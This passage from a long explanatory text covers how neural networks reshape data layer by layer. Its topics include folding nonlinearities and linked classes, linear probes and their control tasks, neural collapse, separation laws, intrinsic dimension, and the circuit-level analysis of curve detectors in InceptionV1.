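With folding, a single layer of two neurons can separate the disc from the ring. If the neurons output |x| and |y|, their sum is below 0.48 everywhere in the disc and above 0.66 everywhere in the ring, so the line |x| + |y| = 0.55 separates the classes.

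A residual block, which adds its input to the output of its layers, can fold using only ReLU:

|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x)

For x = −3 this gives −3 + 2×3 = 3. Each part is monotonic, and adding them produces the fold. This stretches the meaning of "width" a little, because the block keeps the two original values while it computes ReLU(−x) for both coordinates, so it holds four numbers at once. The comparing network for exclusive-or had no second path to carry the original values, and it used both its neurons to compute one absolute value, |x₁ − x₂|.

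Ren and Lim also show how to unlink the two circles with folds. A slightly shortened version of their construction has three steps:

- Fold the first coordinate. X becomes (|cos t|, sin t, 0), and Y does not change because 1 + cos s is never negative.
- Subtract 1 from the first coordinate. X becomes (|cos t| − 1, sin t, 0), and Y becomes (cos s, 0, sin s).
- Fold all three coordinates. X becomes (1 − |cos t|, |sin t|, 0), and Y becomes (|cos s|, 0, |sin s|).

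The first step unlinks the loops by laying the left half of X over the right half. This turns the closed circle into an open arc, which can slip out of Y. After the last step, the first coordinate minus the second plus the third is at most 0 on X and at least 1 on Y, so the plane where this sum equals ½ separates them.

Some nonlinearities fold data by themselves. GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Its value is about −0.004 at x = −3, −0.17 at x = −0.75 and 0 at x = 0, so it falls and then rises as x increases. A layer can shift and rescale its data into this shallow dip. Swish, another common nonlinearity, has a similar dip.

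Attention can also fold. Ren and Lim give an attention layer two copies of one coordinate, marked with different positions, and choose the weights so that the output traces a smoothed V near zero. They remove the transformer's residual connections, which would already allow folding.

The other way to separate the classes is to use wider layers. ReLU networks of width d + 1 can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, including one that is near 0 on one class and near 1 on the other. Such a network does not need to unlink the shapes within the original space.

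Olah's claim about width therefore holds for networks that use only matrices, biases and monotonic nonlinearities, including the ReLU networks his theorem left out, but not for networks with folding nonlinearities or residual connections. Every standard transformer has residual connections.

### What training finds

Ren and Lim tested the theorem on 6,000 points sampled from a thickened Hopf link, which consists of two interlocked rings. They used networks with three neurons per layer, trained each one 30 times from different random starting weights, and measured its accuracy on points held out from training.

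| Layers | ReLU, mean | ReLU, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3% | 92.8% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 92.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 63.1% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 12 | 57.7% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| 16 | 53.5% | 91.4% | 72.8% | 92.6% |
| 20 | 50.3% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 90.1% |

No ReLU network without residual connections exceeded 92.8% accuracy. ReLU networks with residual connections averaged between 96.6% and 98.5% at depths from three to eight layers, and the best run at each depth reached 100%.

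The theorem predicts that the plain ReLU networks will fall short of perfect accuracy, but not that they will stop near 93%. A network can stretch the place where the rings interlock until very few points lie there, and get only those points wrong. Olah suspected that accuracy could come arbitrarily close to 100% this way. The ceiling near 93% therefore also depends on how Ren and Lim trained the networks. Training matters for the GELU networks too, since their average accuracy of about 90% means that most runs did not produce the fold.

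Ren and Lim also followed the two curves through the layers of the best network of each kind. At the input, the smallest distance between the curves was 0.83. In the plain ReLU network, it fell to 0.06 after the first layer and to zero after the second, where the curves collided. In the GELU network, the linking number was already 0 after the first layer, with the curves still 0.11 apart, and by the last layer the distance was 1.41.

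The advantage of folding is less clear in higher dimensions. For one pair of linked spheres in five-dimensional space, the best plain ReLU network of width five reached 98.6%, compared with 100% with residual connections and 98.8% with GELU. With 50 pairs, the best results were 80.2% for plain ReLU, 80.9% with residual connections and 84.8% with GELU, so residual connections hardly helped, although in theory they allow the same folds as GELU.

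Networks also needed more than the minimum extra width to improve. On ten pairs of linked spheres in seven dimensions, ReLU networks averaged 87.9% accuracy at width seven and 86.7% at width eight, where the obstacle no longer exists. At width 35 they averaged 99.6%.

### Bending, and slicing from the side

Keup and Helias use "folding" differently, to mean that ReLU bends the data into a dimension the data did not previously occupy, as the three neurons did with the disc and ring. They argue that this is the main way a network makes classes linearly separable, because one layer can make several bends and later layers can bend the result again.

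They found only one way to separate a disc from a ring with two neurons per layer, and it is much slower. Each layer cuts a slice off the ring and pushes it to one side, which they call shear. Their example has seven layers, all with the same weights and biases, and each removes the next slice. In three dimensions the cuts would have to spiral around the inner class, like peeling an orange.

Keup and Helias describe the result of the seven layers as linearly separable. If the ring is unbroken, however, the theorem rules out an exact separation, so at least a small part of one class must end up on the wrong side. A finite sample may contain no points from that part.

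To see which method a larger network uses, they trained a network with 10 input numbers and two hidden layers of 100 neurons to classify poker hands. If it relied on shear alone, some neurons would have weight vectors lying almost entirely within the subspace the data occupy. They found none. This is one fairly small task, and they have not rigorously calculated how much less efficient shear is.

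### How trained layers simplify shapes

Most networks are wide enough to avoid these limits, so they can change the shape of the data. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) used Betti numbers to track these changes. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc and a ring each have one piece, but only the ring has a loop.

They trained networks on three artificial problems: nine discs inside the holes of a larger disc, nine pairs of linked rings, and nine sets of nested spherical shells. The networks took two or three inputs, mostly had 15 neurons per layer, and classified almost every point correctly. In nearly all of them, each class ended up as one piece with no holes. ReLU networks simplified the data fastest and tanh networks slowest, and the loops of the linked rings lasted through more layers than any other feature.

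In exact arithmetic tanh is a homeomorphism, so it should not remove any holes. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the changes to rounding, because a computer stores the tanh of a large number as exactly 1, which merges different points. The measurement may also contribute, because they estimated the Betti numbers from a finite sample at a fixed scale, where a loop squeezed nearly flat can look filled in.

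On real data, the results depended on the choice of scale. For images of the handwritten digit zero, the Betti numbers at the finest scale added up to 525 at the input. The total fell to 1 by the sixth layer of a ReLU network, and to 9 after ten tanh layers. For the same images, the total started at 6 at a coarser scale and at 1 at the coarsest, where there was nothing to simplify. In *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, Shahidullah (2022) found a similar progression on one artificial shape, with early layers that roughly preserved its topology and deeper ones that changed it.

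Two linked rings and two rings lying side by side have the same Betti numbers but different linking numbers, and only the side-by-side pair is linearly separable. That pair is separable with both holes intact, so a network does not have to fill a ring's hole to classify it. Naitzat and colleagues observed that their trained networks removed holes, but linear separability did not require this.

### Looking for links in photographs

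Ren and Lim looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reduced each photograph from 3,072 numbers to three by keeping only the directions in which the images vary most. They then joined neighbouring images of the same class into closed loops and calculated the linking numbers between loops from different classes.

Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in at least eight of eleven repetitions. Deer and dogs were linked in ten, and frogs and ships in two. Classifiers confused the frequently linked pairs about three times as often as the rarely linked ones.

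Ren and Lim also trained image classifiers with no layer wider than the input. On deer and dogs, the best nonmonotonic nonlinearity reached 90.8% and the best monotonic one reached 89.6%. On frogs and ships, they reached 97.9% and 97.8%. When Ren and Lim added residual connections, the difference on deer and dogs disappeared, as the theory predicts.

This is weak evidence that linking makes photographs hard to classify. Deer and dogs look alike, which could explain the confusion even if linking had no effect, and a gap of 1.2 percentage points could come from differences in how well the networks train. The reduction to three dimensions is a bigger problem. When Ren and Lim used random directions instead, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for their original method under the same conditions, so links appear easily in three-dimensional pictures of this data.

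That matters because of the theorem's condition on dimensions. Two loops can be linked in three dimensions but never in 3,072, where the dimensions of two linked shapes must add up to 3,071. In their lay summary of *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim refer to "tangles hiding in real photos". In the paper, they call the evidence correlational and make no claim about links in the full space of pixels.

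## Image classifiers measured layer by layer

The limits on narrow networks do not apply to standard image classifiers. Since 2016, researchers have measured how far trained classifiers separate their classes, and in which layers.

### Probing each layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a trained network. They run labelled images through the network, record each image's activations h at that layer, and fit a readout softmax(Wh + b) that predicts the labels, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe's error on images outside its training set measures how well flat boundaries in that layer's representation space divide the classes.

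Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, tried this on ResNet-50, a residual network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel of a layer (one filter's responses across the whole image) into a single number.

| Place in the network | Numbers per image | Error on validation images |
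|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 94% falling to 88% |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 87% falling to 76% |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77% falling to 51% |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41% falling to 31% |

The error fell at almost every block, although the training objective applies directly only to the last layer. Alain and Bengio call any separability in the middle layers a by-product.

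Deeper probes received more numbers per image, but this explains little of the improvement. The error barely changed when that number doubled from 256 to 512, or from 512 to 1,024, and then fell by 26 points across the six blocks that all had 1,024. The error for the input is less informative, because pooling left only three numbers per photograph, one for each colour.

The layers can only preserve or lose information about the label, but they make the classes easier to tell apart by putting that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognise the lion quickly.

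Some of this happens without any training. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random, and the first ReLU reduced it the most.

### Neural collapse

In the last hidden layer, the classes can end up in an arrangement much more specific than linear separability. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images. The objective function can still improve at that stage, because it also rewards confidence. They used three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and trained 480 networks in all. Four changes happened together, which they named neural collapse:

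- The activations of all training images in a class shrink towards one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, which is as wide as possible.
- The readout's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

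The angle depends only on the number of classes, C. If we scale the centred means to length 1, they add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

C + C(C − 1) cos θ = 0, which gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

Three classes form a triangle with 120 degrees between the means. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96.4 degrees.

Whenever the centred means have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1), even if the individual angles differ widely, so the average alone is not evidence that the angles are equal. Abrahao (2026) points this out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and withdraws evidence of this kind from an earlier version of the paper. The objection does not apply to the result of Papyan and colleagues, because they also measured how much the cosines varied between pairs of classes and found that the variation approached zero.

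They also proved that once the images have collapsed onto equally spaced means, the best linear readout aligns with those means and assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

A collapsed network separates its training images with a wide margin, but this made only a small difference to new images. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, DenseNet's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%, so more than a third of new photographs were on the wrong side of a boundary. (These accuracies are low partly because the training used only 600 images per class.)

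Researchers disagree about how much new images collapse, if at all. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 network did not collapse on test images from CIFAR-10, and that in some cases more collapse on the training images went with worse test performance. In an interview with AIhub, members of the original team said they do see collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) argues that pushing the classes too far apart can cause overfitting, because the features that work on new data require some entanglement between classes.

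### How the layers share the work

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured the data at every layer with a quantity they call separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

Here SS_w is a matrix describing how far the points spread around their class means, SS_b describes how far the class means spread around the overall mean, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. With a single activation, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. If two equally large classes have means 0 and 4 and each has variance 1, both means lie 2 from the overall mean, so the variance between classes is 2² = 4 and D = 1/4.

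Doubling every activation multiplies both variances by four and leaves D unchanged. He and Su note that linear transformations in general have little effect on D, so the reduction depends on the nonlinearities.

In trained networks, they found that each layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ:

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

where l is the number of layers the data have passed through. For a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818. At that rate D halves every 3.45 layers, and after 19 layers it is at about 2% of its starting value. Across nine networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of D was −0.997 or stronger.

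Before training, D can increase from layer to layer. Early in training, the lower layers reduce it faster than the upper ones. In the 20-layer network, the layers began to divide the work evenly at epoch 100.

He and Su call this a law, but it depends on the network's architecture and training. It appeared only with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations across a batch of examples. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. Some networks with good test accuracy did not follow it, and nobody had explained why the others did. He and Su also calculated D on training data.

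A low D does not guarantee linear separability either. If the two classes in the example above have bell-shaped distributions, the best threshold still leaves 2.3% of each class on the wrong side. If one class is instead spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the other from 11 to 21, D is slightly higher, at about 0.28, but a threshold at 10.5 separates them perfectly.

### Low-dimensional but not flat

People sometimes describe the layers as flattening crumpled data. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues tested this by estimating the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe where the points lie. A curved wire in a room has intrinsic dimension 1, because one number gives the position along it.

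Their method compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is 1/μᵈ. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away half the time on a line, but only about once in 1,024 cases in ten dimensions. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of d.

Ansuini and colleagues applied the method to 14 image classifiers. The dimension typically rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families it peaked between 100 and 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer it was between 12 and 25, although that layer had 512 to 4,096 neurons. Networks with a lower final dimension made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94.

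Principal component analysis tests for flatness by finding the straight directions that capture the most variation. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 directions to capture 90% of the variance, but the intrinsic dimension was only about 18. The data therefore lie on a curved surface that has about 18 dimensions but bends through many more. A flat boundary can still separate the classes on such a surface, as long as each class stays on its own side.

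The estimates are not exact counts of coordinates. Matrices and ReLU can bend or squash a surface but cannot increase its dimension, so the rise in the early layers must come from the scale at which the method measures the data. In one experiment, Ansuini and colleagues added a random overall brightness to each image of a handwritten digit. The images now varied in one more way, but the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3 because the large differences in brightness had stretched the data along one direction. A network trained on these images showed the same rise and fall as the large classifiers, perhaps because its early layers removed the brightness differences. The question is still open, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) starts from the fact that all previous studies found estimates that vary between layers.

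### How cheap a flat boundary is

Linear separability is less impressive when the space has many dimensions. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a hyperplane can produce:

C(N, d) = 2 × the sum of (N − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1

Here d is the number of adjustable constants in the boundary, including the bias. The formula holds when the points have no special alignments, such as three on one line in a plane. A line in the plane has two weights and a bias, so d = 3, and it can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labelings it cannot produce are exclusive-or and its reverse.

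Dividing the count by 2ᴺ gives the share of all labellings that a hyperplane can produce. This equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. For d = 100, the share drops quickly once there are more than about 200 points.

| Number of points | Share of labellings that are linearly separable |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 180 | 93% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 220 | 9% |
| 300 | less than one in 100 million |

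A probe with 2,048 inputs and a bias can therefore divide 2,049 images into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. A perfect score on the probe's training images would then give us no information about the network. Alain and Bengio avoided this problem by reporting errors on validation images.

Single points are even easier to separate. According to *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-Dimensional Spherical Layer*, a hyperplane can usually separate any one point from all the rest, even if the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension.

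Real classes are also easier to separate than random ones. *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data* reports that the raw images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are unexpectedly easy to separate linearly, and relates this to the tendency of nearby images to share a label.

A more demanding measure uses whole objects instead of single points. The activations that one object produces across all its changes in appearance form an object manifold, and a hyperplane must put every point of the manifold on the correct side. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes how to score a layer by its capacity, the largest number of object manifolds that a hyperplane can divide into two random groups with high probability. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*,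 relate this capacity to the geometry of the manifolds.

### Networks that fit random labels

Cover's count applies to points that stay where they are, but a network can move them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 photographs after replacing their labels with random ones. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

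| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| MLP with three layers of 512 | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| MLP with three layers of 512 | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

A training accuracy of 100% means that the readout has separated the classes in the last hidden layer. For the MLP, that layer has 512 neurons, and the training set has 50,000 images. A random labelling of that many fixed points would almost never be linearly separable in 512 dimensions, so training must have moved the images' representations to positions where the readout could separate them by their random labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and on ImageNet a larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

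Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights and biases can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The construction uses d weights to define a direction along which all the points have different positions. Each point has its own neuron, with a bias that switches the neuron on just before that point. The readout weights are then set in order along the direction, each making the output correct at its neuron's point. Neurons further along are still off there, so their weights don't affect that output. The counting network for exclusive-or works in much the same way, with x₁ + x₂ as the direction.

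*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for classical learning theory. A network that can fit random labels is not limited to simple functions, so such a limit can't explain why it does well on new data.

Other measurements can still differ between the two kinds of training. When Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits, the intrinsic dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of shrinking. Layers trained on shuffled labels may still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network learn a later task, although it can also hurt when the later layers have become too specialised.

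### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

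| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe learns random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

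A probe may score high on random tags partly because the representation helps with this control task. If the representation identifies each word clearly, for example, the probe has less to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.5% of random tags right and therefore looked unselective, although other tests in the same work pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Researchers still use control tasks, though the controls have become more specific to each experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting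 position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Separable does not mean used

Large image classifiers often separate their training data perfectly, but so do networks trained on random labels, which fail on new data.

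Even if a layer separates new data well, the network may not use that separation. It does use it in the last hidden layer, because the readout draws flat boundaries there. But an earlier layer feeds into more hidden neurons, and the weights of the probe used to test it are not part of the network.

We can see the difference by adding a third neuron, ReLU(x₁), to the counting network and giving it a readout weight of zero. A probe on the hidden layer can then read x₁ perfectly, including on new inputs between 0 and 1. Without the extra neuron, the probe couldn't do this, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations. But the network's answer never depends on the new neuron. To find out whether a network uses what a probe decodes, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as in the interchange interventions described earlier.

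### Separability in language models

In a language model the classes are tokens, so we can ask whether the unembedding separates contexts by the token that comes next. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which people expect neural collapse:

- The number of classes is at most the layer's width plus one.
- Every class has the same number of examples.
- Very similar inputs have the same label.
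- Training continues well after the errors have reached zero.

Language models normally meet none of them. Wu and Papyan trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of artificial children's stories. The collection has 29,233 different tokens, but their widest model had a width of only 1,024.

When there are more tokens than dimensions, the class means can't all be at equal angles to each other, but the classes can still be linearly separable. For example, thousands of points can lie on a circle in two dimensions, and a weight vector pointing at any one of them gives that point the highest score, though by a very small margin.

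Ambiguity is a more basic obstacle. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. The same context always produces the same activations, so no boundary, flat or curved, can separate the cases with a comma from those without. The best the model can do is give the comma a probability of about 75%. The linear readout therefore has to produce accurate probabilities rather than divide the contexts into classes without error.

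Parts of neural collapse still appeared as Wu and Papyan made their models larger and trained them longer. Contexts with the same next token clustered more tightly, the class means spread out more evenly, and the readout's predictions matched the nearest-mean rule more often. But the readout's weight vectors did not line up with the class means.

The task, rather than the transformer architecture, seems to prevent full collapse. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli that neural collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers.

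He and Su's first law did not hold for the language model BERT, but they later proposed another in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024). They fitted a linear formula to each layer's activations to predict the next token's number in the vocabulary list. In models such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mamba, each layer reduced the unexplained share of the variance by roughly the same factor. For GPT-1 this factor was about 0.993, so the unexplained share fell by about 7% over its 12 layers.

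This is a strange way to measure language prediction because token numbers are arbitrary labels. Tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common, yet the formula treats them as nearly the same answer. Many tokenizers also give common tokens lower numbers, so the fit may partly measure how well a layer predicts whether the next token is common. The regular pattern needs an explanation, but it is not evidence that tokens become linearly separable.

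Abrahao divided the variation in the late-layer activations of 14 language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, into three parts. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variation was between contexts that had the same next token, 4% to 13% was between tokens of the same category, and 4% to 12% was between categories. In GPT-2 XL, variation between contexts with the same next token made up 69%. In full neural collapse, it would be zero.

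Abrahao argues that the variation within categories stores information about the context, which the model needs to choose between tokens of the same category, rather than showing that the model needs more training or parameters. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proved that some of this variation must remain if the choice depends on context. The measurements fit this view, because the proportions showed no consistent trend with model size and training did not steadily tighten the categories. In the Pythia models, the share of variation between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six sizes, while the models' predictions kept improving.

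## An image network whose weights were read one neuron at a time

Probes and separability scores describe a whole layer at once. In 2018 Chris Olah began tracing the individual weights of an image classifier, and several colleagues at OpenAI joined him. They mostly studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters and sorts ImageNet photographs into classes. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that single weights become meaningful once you understand the features they connect.

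### Weights that can be printed as pictures

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The neuron's output is a map with one activation for each position.

In the first layer, every cell of the grid holds three weights, for red, green and blue. Three numbers also specify a colour, so we can print the grid as a picture. If the picture shows dark and light stripes at 45 degrees, the neuron responds to edges and stripes at that angle. For most first-layer neurons in vision models, the picture shows either stripes like these, which researchers call Gabor filters, or a contrast between two colours.

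From the second layer on, a neuron's inputs are other neurons, often hundreds of them, and each cell in its weight grid holds one weight per input. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) suggests a quick way to view such a grid by compressing the inputs into three combinations and displaying them as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures have a clear spatial structure, and in the last few layers of some networks they consist of horizontal bands. But they do not explain what the weights do, because the colours no longer stand for anything in the photograph.

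### Labelling both ends of a weight

Voss and colleagues first label the neurons. Their main tool is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one neuron's activation, producing an image that excites the neuron very strongly. They also look at dataset examples, the real photographs that excite the neuron most. They liken the labels to variable names, which fits Olah's comparison of weights to a compiled program.

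With a label at each end, they display the weights between two neurons as a grid. One neuron in a mid-to-late layer called mixed4c responds to cars. Its weights from window detectors are positive near the top of the grid, and its weights from wheel detectors are positive near the bottom. A much simplified version needs only two weights of 1, a bias of −1.5 and a ReLU:

| Image | Windows above | Wheels below | Sum with bias | Activation |
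|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| House | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Upside-down car | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The same weights would describe a detector for dogs' heads if the inputs were "eyes above" and "snout below". Only the labels distinguish the two cases, and they come from activations, so this method uses more than the weights. Someone has to run the network on many images first to get the labels, and a label can easily miss a kind of image that the collection lacks.

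The car neuron has many inputs besides windows and wheels. To summarise them, Voss and colleagues take all the weights in one cell of the grid and generate an image that excites that combination of input neurons. The images show windows for the upper cells and wheels for the lower cells. The method works less well if a cell responds to several unrelated things, because a single image cannot show them all.

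They also have to decide which weights to look at, and usually choose the largest. They say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in the many small weights they leave out.

### Paths that skip a layer

When the neurons of interest are two or more layers apart, Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights by multiplying the weight matrices along the path, treating each nonlinearity as if it were linear. The same algebra collapses a stack of purely linear layers into one.

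Expanded weights can make a neuron simpler to describe. One neuron in the layer mixed3b receives its strongest weights from five detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. It is hard to tell from these weights what the five have in common. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that they add up to a test for the absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also let researchers skip InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into a few and often have neurons with several meanings.

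The method fails when a network needs its nonlinearity to compute the output. The comparing network for exclusive-or outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The expanded weight from x₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, and the one from x₂ is also 0, although the output depends on both inputs.

Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, which often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Boundary detectors in the next layer combine neurons that detect this contrast in opposite directions. Fine texture excites a boundary detector through one path and inhibits it through the other, so the expanded weights cancel and texture wrongly appears to have no effect.

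### Ten neurons for curves

The team's most detailed study concerns ten neurons in mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together they cover most orientations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested these neurons in several ways before trying to explain the weights.

When researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its activation fell and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also drew artificial curves, which let them vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changes in colour or brightness made little difference, but barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

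For one of the ten neurons, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images that activated it most strongly were nearly all curves in the correct orientation. Strong activations are rare, though, so the team also weighted each level of activation by its size and by how often it occurs. By this measure, images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation.

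That leaves 45% for images without a labelled curve. Some of these images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because staring at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires. This is plausible, but the hand labels alone cannot rule out that the neuron has a second, weaker function.

The weights provide separate evidence that the ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves. The layer before mixed3b has simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each of the ten neurons. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. If the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

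When one neuron detects a curve and another detects the same curve rotated by 90 degrees, the second neuron's weights are roughly the first's rotated by 90 degrees, so explaining one of the ten detectors nearly explains them all. Olah and colleagues note that the grids of weights are products of two sets of weights on either side of a bottleneck, and that multiplying them ignores one ReLU.

### Rebuilding the curve neurons by hand

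If this explanation is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built one without copying the trained values. They wrote a short program to fill in the weights of a blank network. Stripe filters feed detectors for rough lines, which feed detectors for cleaner lines and small curves, which feed the full curve detectors. The network has hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 weights. The program could be short because it only had to rotate one pattern to produce each family of neurons.

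The team then showed both networks the same drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the rebuilt neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations, and *Zoom In* says that they "significantly mimic" them. Neither phrase measures how closely the two sets of neurons agree. The rebuilt neurons were less robust to colour and texture, so the explanation leaves out whatever makes the trained neurons more robust.

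*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical account of this kind of research, takes the resemblance as evidence that the team had correctly divided the circuit into parts. The resemblance alone would not establish this, since the two exclusive-or networks gave the same answers by different methods. But the curved pattern is also visible in the trained weights, which makes the case stronger. It is fair to conclude that the team found a method that detects curves and that the network uses something close to it, though details are still missing.

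Changing the trained network tests an explanation more directly. InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several layers before a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. When the researchers removed a neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, as expected from this explanation.

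### Do the labels hold up?

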